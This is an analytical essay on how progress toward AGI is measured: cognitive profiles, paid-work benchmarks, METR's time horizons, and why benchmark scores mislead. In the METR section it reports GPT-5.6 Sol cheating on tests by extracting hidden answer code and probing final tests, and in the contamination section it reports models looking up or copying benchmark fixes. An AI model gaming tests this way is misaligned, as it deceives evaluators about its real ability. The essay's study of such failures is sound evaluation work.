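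Even a complete profile could hide uneven performance within a single faculty. Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) reports a speech in which Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said today's AI has "jagged intelligence". The article's example is models that can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad yet make mistakes in elementary mathematics. A good average score in mathematics could hide those mistakes.

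A newer DeepMind test checks for this kind of failure. Kelly (2026), in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, announced the set of 544 prompts on 24 November. It tests whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). That standard is hard to meet, because a model with a 95% chance of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt has only about a 60% chance of getting it right ten times in a row (0.95¹⁰). DeepMind is also offering $50,000 in prizes to people who find simple tasks that the best models still get wrong.

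### Do human abilities carry over to machines?

CHC theory groups abilities by how they vary among people, and they might vary differently among machines. Krakauer tested this by treating language models like people taking a set of tests, using published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks. For the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, a single factor explained 90% of the variation. An earlier study of 591 models, by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, found that a single factor explained 66% of the variation on a wider set of tests. On this evidence, abilities correlate at least as strongly in language models as in people.

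But scores on different tests could rise together across models without anything like human g. Companies design each model to beat the last one, so early models score poorly across the tests and later ones score well. The models also learn from much of the same text, and their developers work to improve scores on the same benchmarks. Krakauer points out all three problems. Ilić and Gignac concluded that their results were better described as achievement than as intelligence, because they found little evidence of fluid reasoning.

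The pattern may also be weakening. On four of the benchmarks, one factor explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released after September 2024. Krakauer suggests that the newer reasoning models have become more specialised, but acknowledges that the later group had only four models. With so few, one factor would explain at least a third of the variation even if the abilities were unrelated, so the drop is very weak evidence.

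None of the five core benchmarks tests long-term memory storage or hearing. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing memories, so a tester can't infer a model's memory from its mathematical ability, although one might with a person. Both groups can reply that they don't need this inference, because they test every ability directly. This is a good reply, and it means they are using human psychology mainly as a checklist, which might still leave out something that matters in a machine. Burnell and colleagues expect to revise their checklist, and have already added the direct perception of text, whereas people can take in text only through their eyes, ears or fingertips.

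A test question may also measure something different in a machine. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that evidence for CHC theory in people can't settle whether adapted questions measure the same property in AI. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks on the text tasks for working memory, such as updating a short list of numbers. People find these tasks difficult because they can hold only a few items in mind, but a language model has the whole list in its input. The tasks were too easy to separate the two models, though Hendrycks and colleagues say that GPT-5 is better at handling long texts and that this improvement appears in the reading scores instead.

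DeepMind proposes judging a system by what it accomplishes and varying the format of the tasks, so that a trick that works on one format fails on another. I think this is mostly right. A system that can solve new problems in many forms deserves credit even if its method is unfamiliar. But testers still have to exclude methods that let a system succeed without the ability being tested. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a history question meant to test memory. If the system can search the internet, the question tests how well it searches.

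The lack of human scores is a more basic problem, and so far neither group has solved it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare machines with a well-educated adult, but they set their cutoffs without giving the whole set of tasks to a group of such adults. They say that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything tested, rather than an ordinary person with a degree. Many graduates would presumably lose points on calculus, music or art history, so a system could match the typical graduate with a score well below 100%, though nobody knows how far below.

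Burnell and colleagues would measure this, but the three profiles in their paper describe invented systems, and there may still be no complete profile of a real one. Their sample of people would have to be large. With 200 people, a system that outperformed half of them could be anywhere from about the 43rd to the 57th percentile. Only about two people in such a sample would be above the 99th percentile, so the sample could hardly support a claim that a system had reached that level. Each person would also have to complete tasks for all ten faculties, and the tasks would have to stay secret afterwards.

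## Can paid work and task length serve as the test?

Psychologists' tests still lack a full set of human scores to compare machines with, but paid work already has a human baseline. People do each job, and an employer or customer has decided what counts as good enough. OpenAI's charter uses this baseline when it defines AGI by economically valuable work. Researchers have recently built tests from samples of such work and from how long people take to complete tasks.

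### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers, suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". A machine would have to do the jobs people are ordinarily paid to do, and researchers would measure progress by the fraction it could do acceptably. The sample jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner, so a machine would need a body to do them all. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the test as even more demanding than Goertzel's robot student test.

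A company can't easily fake success at paid work for long, because a customer who pays for bookkeeping will eventually find out whether the accounts are correct. The result also matters to people with no interest in theories of intelligence, since most adults depend on wages.

But a machine can take over jobs without being intelligent. Most American workers farmed in 1800, and fewer than 2% do now. Tractors and combine harvesters would score very high on a test based on the jobs of 1800, although a harvester can only harvest. To address this, Nilsson asked for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. The score is therefore evidence of generality only if one system does all the jobs and learns them in something like the way a new employee does.

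Economic tests also leave out abilities that people use without pay, such as raising a child or maintaining a friendship. Counting automated jobs can understate a machine's ability, because a job it could do may stay with people if the law requires a licensed person or customers prefer a human. A profit target, such as the $100 billion one in OpenAI's reported agreement with Microsoft, measures ability even less directly.

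### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Nobody seems to have run the employment test in full, but two groups published large samples of paid work in the autumn of 2025. *GDPval*, from OpenAI (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. It includes only occupations whose work is mostly digital, such as law and accountancy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. A typical task consists of a brief and some reference files, and requires a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a legal memo or a set of slides.

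An expert in the same occupation then compares the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie. At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, with experts rating its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Because ties count in the model's favour, a model as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If graders called a tie in 10% of comparisons, it would score 55%. OpenAI had an interest in the result, but a rival's model won, which is some evidence against bias.

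*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tested AI systems on whole projects that freelancers had already completed for clients. The projects included animations, architectural designs, games and reports. Evaluators compared the AI's files with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or 6 out of 240.

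| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 220 public tasks | 240 freelance projects |
| Average time for a person | about 7 hours | about 29 hours |
| Success means | as good as or better than an expert's work | a client would accept it |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score by March 2026 | 83% | about 4% |

At launch, GDPval's results suggested that AI had nearly caught up with professionals, while those of the Remote Labor Index suggested it could do almost none of their work. The kind of work explains part of the difference. GDPval's tasks mainly involve producing office documents, which language models are good at, while many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects need video, sound or three-dimensional models. GDPval's tasks are also shorter and better specified. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better when a task supplied more context,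 which employees often have to find for themselves in ordinary work.

Whole projects are also harsher because one bad part can spoil the rest. Suppose a project has five parts, and a system has an independent 48% chance of doing each one acceptably. Its chance of delivering an acceptable project is

0.48⁵ ≈ 2.5%

The same level of skill can produce both a score near 50% and a score near zero. The real projects don't divide up so neatly, and the match with Manus's score is a coincidence.

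The gap grew after launch. OpenAI reported 70.9% on GDPval for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 the following March, while the best score on the freelance projects had risen by only a point or two. All these figures predate GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show whether the gap has since narrowed.

The Remote Labor Index is closer to Nilsson's idea in one respect, because a client paid for each project, but GDPval covers a wider range of occupations. Neither includes colleagues, clients who change their minds halfway through, or physical work such as cleaning a floor. Burnell and colleagues cite both papers as examples of testing that should accompany their cognitive profiles. They expect tests of real work to better predict economic effects, and cognitive tests to better explain why a system failed.

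### How METR measures a time horizon

A percentage on GDPval can't be meaningfully compared with one on the Remote Labor Index. METR, the nonprofit that timed programmers with and without AI, uses task length as a common scale. Its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), defines a system's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that human time lets testers put very easy and very hard tasks on one graph. Benchmarks saturate so fast that hardly any can measure both GPT-2, which struggled to write a paragraph, and a model that writes complex programs.

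METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the answer.
2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For some tasks METR has only an expert's estimate.
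3. It runs the model six times on each task. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model cheated.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the length at which it crosses 80%.

One way to write the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The graph of p against the logarithm of t is a logistic curve, shaped like a stretched S.

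Suppose one programmer fixes a bug in 30 minutes, another takes two hours and a third gives up. The geometric mean of the two successful times is √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes, so this is a one-hour task. Now suppose a system succeeds in 80% of its runs on 15-minute tasks, 50% on one-hour tasks and 20% on four-hour tasks. The formula fits all three results with h = 60 minutes and b = 1:

- 1 / (1 + 15/60) = 80%
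- 1 / (1 + 60/60) = 50%
- 1 / (1 + 240/60) = 20%

The system's 50% horizon is one hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. An employer who needed 99% reliability could trust it only with tasks that take a person at most 36 seconds (60/99 of a minute). METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

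The horizon measures task difficulty. People often take it to be how long a model can work unsupervised, but AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that a model has an even chance at every task of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

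### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

In January 2026 METR recalculated its figures with a larger set of tasks. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had raised recent models' horizons by up to about a fifth. The figures down to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's January table (METR, 2026), so the correction would lower some of them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the figure for Claude Opus 4.6.

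| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours | before |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours | before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours | before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours | before |
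| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours | after |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | – | after |

An error of a fifth is small compared with a rise from minutes to hours, but the growth rate is less certain. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. In METR's January figures, which use a new set of tasks, it doubled every 89 days from 2024 onwards, compared with 109 days on the older set. Changing the tasks lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. A model's horizon therefore depends on the tasks used to measure it, and part of the apparent acceleration came from changing them.

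*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports another complication, based on a reanalysis of results for 26 systems on METR's 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 started near the bottom of that range, so some of the early growth required little improvement in ability. This can't explain the later rise from one hour to twelve.

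### Too few long tasks

Testers need tasks both shorter and longer than the length at which a model succeeds half the time in order to estimate that length. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence for setting the upper end of its range. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". METR's *February 2026 progress report* acknowledged that even the enlarged set was almost saturated, and METR now warns that it can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

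Cheating made the next important measurement almost useless. In June 2026 METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it caught cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. On another, it hid code in its interim submissions to reveal what the final tests would check. The estimate of its horizon depended on how METR scored these runs:

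- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours
- 71 hours if METR discards those runs, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives the low figure. That seems right for measuring what a model will deliver without cheating, but it may understate the model's ability, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly. Counting cheating as success gives the high figure, which includes credit for breaking the test. Discarding the runs with cheating left no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It based its judgment that Sol was not far beyond other leading models largely on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve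 the report before publication, although METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Some abilities are still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is roughly the pattern one would expect, because training by trial and error works best where a program can check the answer, as in much of coding and mathematics.

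### Other kinds of work

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Gary Marcus, a critic of language models who co-wrote the ten-ability definition of AGI, praised the care that went into METR's tasks but thought it a mistake to measure difficulty by human time and then draw conclusions about thinking in general. He has a point, since multiplying two very long numbers could take a person all day and a computer a fraction of a second, while language models used to miscount the r's in "strawberry". Within METR's own tasks, though, human time does predict failure. Fithian found that difficulty for AI rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes.

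A horizon measured on software tasks may not apply to other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) made rougher estimates for other fields, using other benchmarks. Horizons were growing exponentially in several fields, and those for mathematics competitions and science questions were similar to those for software. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, but were growing at a similar rate. Self-driving was improving more slowly.

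This is good evidence that progress is not confined to programming. It also confirms that no single horizon can measure general ability. If a system can handle two-hour programming tasks but only two-minute tasks in a graphical interface, the two-hour figure is a poor measure of its generality. METR expects horizons across all paid work to differ by factors of thousands or so. A test for AGI would need a separate horizon for each kind of work, and the shortest would probably be the most informative.

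Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. A program can score every answer, nobody else is involved, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. Witkin lists these differences in *Against the METR graph*, and METR had already acknowledged them in its original paper. METR has also found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. Witkin also objects that the people METR timed were a small and biased sample. METR says its times are probably too long for experienced staff, because the professionals it timed had little background in each task, like new employees or freelancers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, yet it was one of the main models in METR's trial in which AI slowed programmers down on projects they knew well.

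Data from inside AI companies now give a more direct comparison. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed its own researchers' tasks without help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

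In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses these data and similar figures from Google to argue that the well-known charts badly overstate what AI can do. He puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear requests and broken tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Horizons projected from METR's results were 33 and 41 times longer. Part of this gap arises because the task lengths are based on different people's working speeds. Naam notes that an expert may be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, which could reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. The projections also came from a general index of AI ability rather than direct measurements of the models' horizons.

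His claim that real progress is slower depends on which horizon he uses. Fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's figures, with the two ranges treated as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October. It doubles roughly every five months, not much slower than on METR's benchmark. The 80% horizon barely moves, from 13 minutes to 16. Each curve rests on only two points, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. But if the pattern is real, agents became much more likely to succeed at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones, and an employer would care about both.

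An employer would also ask what the work costs. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI would achieve the same improvement for the same money. The AI is the better buy below that budget, and the person is the better buy above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. By METR's very uncertain estimate, people spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models started from a highly optimised entry, with up to $10,000 a run, and their expenditure horizons were between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. Even those gains were worth having, since volunteers had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two, but a person with a larger budget would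 have been the better investment.

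## Why can a high score mislead?

AI agents did far worse on real work inside OpenAI and Google than their results on METR's benchmark suggested. Gaps like this are common. Even if a system really answered 90% of a test's questions, people can still be wrong about what it can do, perhaps because it had seen the questions before or because its developers published only their best result.

Many of these problems get worse when people want a score to rise. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government relies on them to control the economy. AI researchers apply Goodhart's law to benchmarks, which become less informative as developers optimise for them.

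### Contamination

A system can answer test questions from memory if they were in its training data, a problem called contamination. Outsiders can rarely inspect that data, but they can write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score falls.

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published with their answers in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write about 1,200 similar problems, called GSM1k, and matched them to the originals for difficulty. A model that had simply learned arithmetic should have done equally well on both sets. Some models, including several from the Phi and Mistral families, scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that were better at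 reproducing GSM8K problems tended to have larger drops. But even the affected models solved many of the new problems, so memory had inflated their scores but did not account for most of their correct answers.

SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, has a similar weakness. It has 500 tasks from 12 open-source projects. A model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes tests it can't see. Because the projects are public, so are the human fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which GPT-5 questioned three other models for up to 15 turns to find out what they remembered. All three reproduced details of the official solutions to certain tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID number to do so. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment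 word for word. This proves that the models had seen some of the answers, but it doesn't show how many points they gained as a result.

According to Hyrax (2026), researchers at Cursor, which makes a code editor, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of the tasks it solved on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind. It found the fixes either in the project's history or on the web. When the researchers blocked access to both, its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor sells a competing model, but that model's score fell by a similar amount. Looked-up fixes accounted for about 55 of Claude's original 87 points, yet its score fell by only about 14. If all the losses came from those tasks, the model could still solve about three-quarters of them by itself. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied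 solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

The fall was much larger on ExploitBench, which tests whether a system can exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI reported a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra, but the model scored 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Memory may not explain the whole 61-point drop, since the new vulnerabilities could also be harder to exploit. The GSM1k study avoided this doubt by matching the difficulty of its two sets.

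Models don't always score lower on unseen questions. FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. OpenAI, which paid for the collection, has access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI initially used for scoring. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 25% on those 28 problems and 55% on the 20 that OpenAI had never seen. Contamination would have produced the opposite pattern, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so it is only modest evidence that OpenAI's access didn't help.

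### Selective reporting

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large companies could test many versions of a model in private and then publish only the best rating. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis and said that any developer could test models before release.

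Choosing the best-scoring of many versions raises the score even when all the versions are equally good. Suppose luck shifts each version's rating with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of 27 such ratings will be about 20 points too high on average. Collecting new votes for the chosen version would remove this error, because its luck is unlikely to repeat.

Fresh votes would not remove the effect of adapting a model to the voters' taste. Meta's first Llama 4 entry, a version it had tuned for conversation, ranked second on the site. The version it released to the public later ranked 32nd. A simple model of Goodhart's law treats each score as the sum of two independent parts, the ability people care about and the system's fit to this particular test. If a developer tries many versions and keeps the one with the best score, then

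expected gain in ability = gain in score × Var(ability) / (Var(ability) + Var(fit))

Here Var is the variance, a measure of how much the versions differ. If they differ equally in ability and fit, half of the gain in score will carry over to other tests. If they differ mainly in fit, most of the gain will not carry over.

### Faulty questions

OpenAI also checked whether the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were fair. At least six experienced programmers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details that the task never mentioned. In one case, the hidden tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so any solution that gave the function another name failed. Another task described one bug, but its tests checked the fixes for three.

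If none of those 82 tasks could be solved fairly, the highest score without cheating would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which would leave almost no room to improve. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, it mentioned in its written reasoning a parameter that the tests required but the task didn't, and correctly recalled roughly when the project had added it. When tests require unstated details, models that remember the original fix have an advantage, so contamination raises scores more.

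OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that test too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* used an automatic filter to flag 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents reviewed these, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken. A separate review by programmers found 249 broken tasks. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the whole test was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

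A score of 80.3% should be impossible if 30% of the tasks can't be solved. But some of the broken tasks had the opposite fault, with tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The programmers thought this was the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents found it in only 4.1%. Models could also have guessed or looked up some of the unstated requirements.

FrontierMath had even more errors, although expert mathematicians had written and reviewed its problems. After re-reviewing a random sample, Epoch AI estimated that about 1 problem in 20 needed correcting. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). A month later, Epoch released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of them. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed another 7 (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*).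 Someone who solved every problem correctly could therefore have scored as little as 62% on the original Tier 4. The corrections raised models' scores but left their ranking broadly the same (Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*).

Hard tests tend to collect questions with wrong official answers because of how people build them. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert questions on many academic subjects. Its organisers kept only questions that leading models had failed. Suppose they had started with 1,000 questions, of which 50 had a wrong official answer, and tried them on a model that could answer 80% of the sound ones. The model would fail 190 of the 950 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, since a correct answer to a faulty question would be marked wrong. Faulty questions would then make up about 50 of the remaining 240, or about 21%,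 up from 5%. In 2025 the research lab FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published research. Artificial Analysis now also lists a revised set of 1,000 questions called HLE-Diamond.

As models improve on any fixed test, they solve the sound questions first, so flawed questions make up a growing share of the ones they still get wrong. Someone who wants to know why the best system still fails 5% of a test should check the answer key before drawing conclusions about the system.

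### The scoring rule

A system that completes nine out of ten steps on every task scores 90% if testers give partial credit and zero if they count only finished tasks. Partial credit makes sense for a user who will check and finish the work, but counting only finished tasks is more useful for someone who plans to file the result unread. Readers need to know which scoring method produced Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, the test of operating a computer.

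OpenAI used both strict and partial-credit scoring when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes. On a data analysis test, it counted a question as correct only if the model got it right on all five attempts, and Astra scored 62.5%. On a legal test, a submission with one material factual error scored zero. But OpenAI used a partial-credit measure to claim that Astra was 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work.

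That comparison also used different sets of tasks. Astra's score covered all 122, while Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard left out nine tasks on which a fallback model had taken over. Fable's score on the full set could vary by up to 7.4 points (9/122) depending on how well it would have done on those nine, and that range is larger than Astra's lead. Excluding those tasks may be fair if the aim is to measure Fable alone, but a customer would receive the fallback model's work too.

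The scoring rule can even make steady progress look sudden. Around 2022, researchers reported that some abilities of language models appeared abruptly once the models reached a certain size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. Suppose an answer has ten symbols, a model gets each one right with independent probability p, and testers give credit only if the whole answer is correct. The score is then p¹⁰:

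| Chance of getting each symbol right | Score for whole answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A tester who looked only at the right-hand column would see almost no change and then a leap, though the model had been improving all along. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the reported jumps on a large collection of tests occurred under two metrics, one of which was this all-or-nothing rule. When they rescored the same outputs with a metric that gave credit for close answers, the jumps they examined mostly turned into gradual improvement. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition systems by choosing harsh metrics.

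This is a good reason not to infer a sudden change inside a model from a sudden rise in its score. The jump may still matter to users, since a ten-digit sum with one wrong digit is wrong. A forecaster who watched only the strict score would get no warning of the jump, which is a reason to also publish a score that gives partial credit.

### Who ran the test

Terminal-Bench 2.1 consists of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. Companies report their own results on it, and often their rivals'. The first two columns of results below come from R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026). The remaining columns come from Terminal-Bench's public leaderboard and show results first with each company's own agent software, then with Terminus 2, a harness that the benchmark's makers supply.

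| Model | Reported by OpenAI | Reported by Anthropic | Leaderboard, company's agent | Leaderboard, Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.0% | – | 83.4% | 78.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 84.3% | 88.0% | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% | 84.3% | 83.1% | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 82.7% | 78.9% | – |

Each company's figures are more favorable to its own models than figures from other sources. GPT-5.5 beats Mythos 5 by nearly four points in OpenAI's figures, but the two tie using Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5. GPT-5.5 leads Fable 5 by 4.6 points in OpenAI's comparison, but by only 0.3 on the leaderboard when each model uses its own company's agent. When both use Terminus 2, Fable 5 leads by 2.2 points.

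A company can honestly report a higher score than outside testers get, because the software around a model can add many points, as it did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, and a company knows best how to set up its own model. When Epoch AI tested o3 on FrontierMath in 2025, it got about 10%, after OpenAI had announced about 25%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, more computing power or a different selection of problems. Some self-reported scores do hold up. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reproduced OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4 using OpenAI's agent. A company's own score is therefore reasonable evidence of what its model can do in a favourable set-up, but poor evidence that the model is a few points better than a rival.

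### Too few questions

OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" Tier 4 of FrontierMath with a score of 98%. The corrected version has 43 problems, but two are public, and Epoch normally scores models on the other 41, where each problem is worth 2.4 points. Vellum, a software company that reproduced OpenAI's table, gives 97.6% for Astra, 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5. These scores match 40, 36 and 30 correct answers out of 41.

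The Wilson interval puts Astra's underlying success rate on problems of this kind between about 87% and 99.6%. A result of 42 out of 43 would give almost the same range, about 88% to 99.6%. Astra's result is therefore consistent with failing as many as one in eight new problems or as few as one in 250.

Astra's ten-point lead over Fable 5.1 is also less certain than it looks. Suppose Astra solved every problem that Fable did and four more. If the two models were equally good, all four would favor the same model by chance one time in eight (2 × 0.5⁴). Any other overlap between their answers would make the evidence weaker. In 2025 Epoch pointed out that GPT-5 Pro's record on Tier 4 was a lead of only one problem and not statistically significant, but headlines about records seldom mention this.

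Many other rankings depend on differences of this size. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 87.64% and GPT-6 Astra second with 87.27%, a gap of about a third of one task. On the newer Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%, a gap of two tasks between first and third place.

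Running every task several times makes a score steadier but can't make up for having few tasks. Five runs on each of 89 tasks give a quite precise estimate of how a model does on those tasks, but a much less precise one of how it would do on 89 new ones.

### Construct validity

A benchmark with thousands of tasks, no contamination and no faulty questions can still mislead people if it doesn't measure what they think it measures. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) made this argument about general ability in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title refers to a children's book in which Grover from Sesame Street visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. He walks through rooms of assorted objects until he reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

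Raji and colleagues argue that any benchmark is a finite collection that particular people made from particular sources for a particular purpose. Researchers had begun to treat success on a few of these collections, such as the ImageNet set of photographs, as progress towards general vision or general language understanding. That inference requires the collection to represent the whole ability, and nobody has a list of all possible tasks from which to draw a fair sample. Adding more tasks makes the collection larger but doesn't solve this problem. Raji and colleagues recommend using benchmarks for specific, well-described abilities.

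*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many were meant to measure qualities such as "reasoning" or "safety" but lacked a settled definition, or used tasks that captured only part of what they had defined. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Some benchmarks also depended on skills they weren't meant to measure. If a model solves a logic puzzle but loses the mark for putting its answer in the wrong format, the score partly measures its ability to follow formatting instructions.

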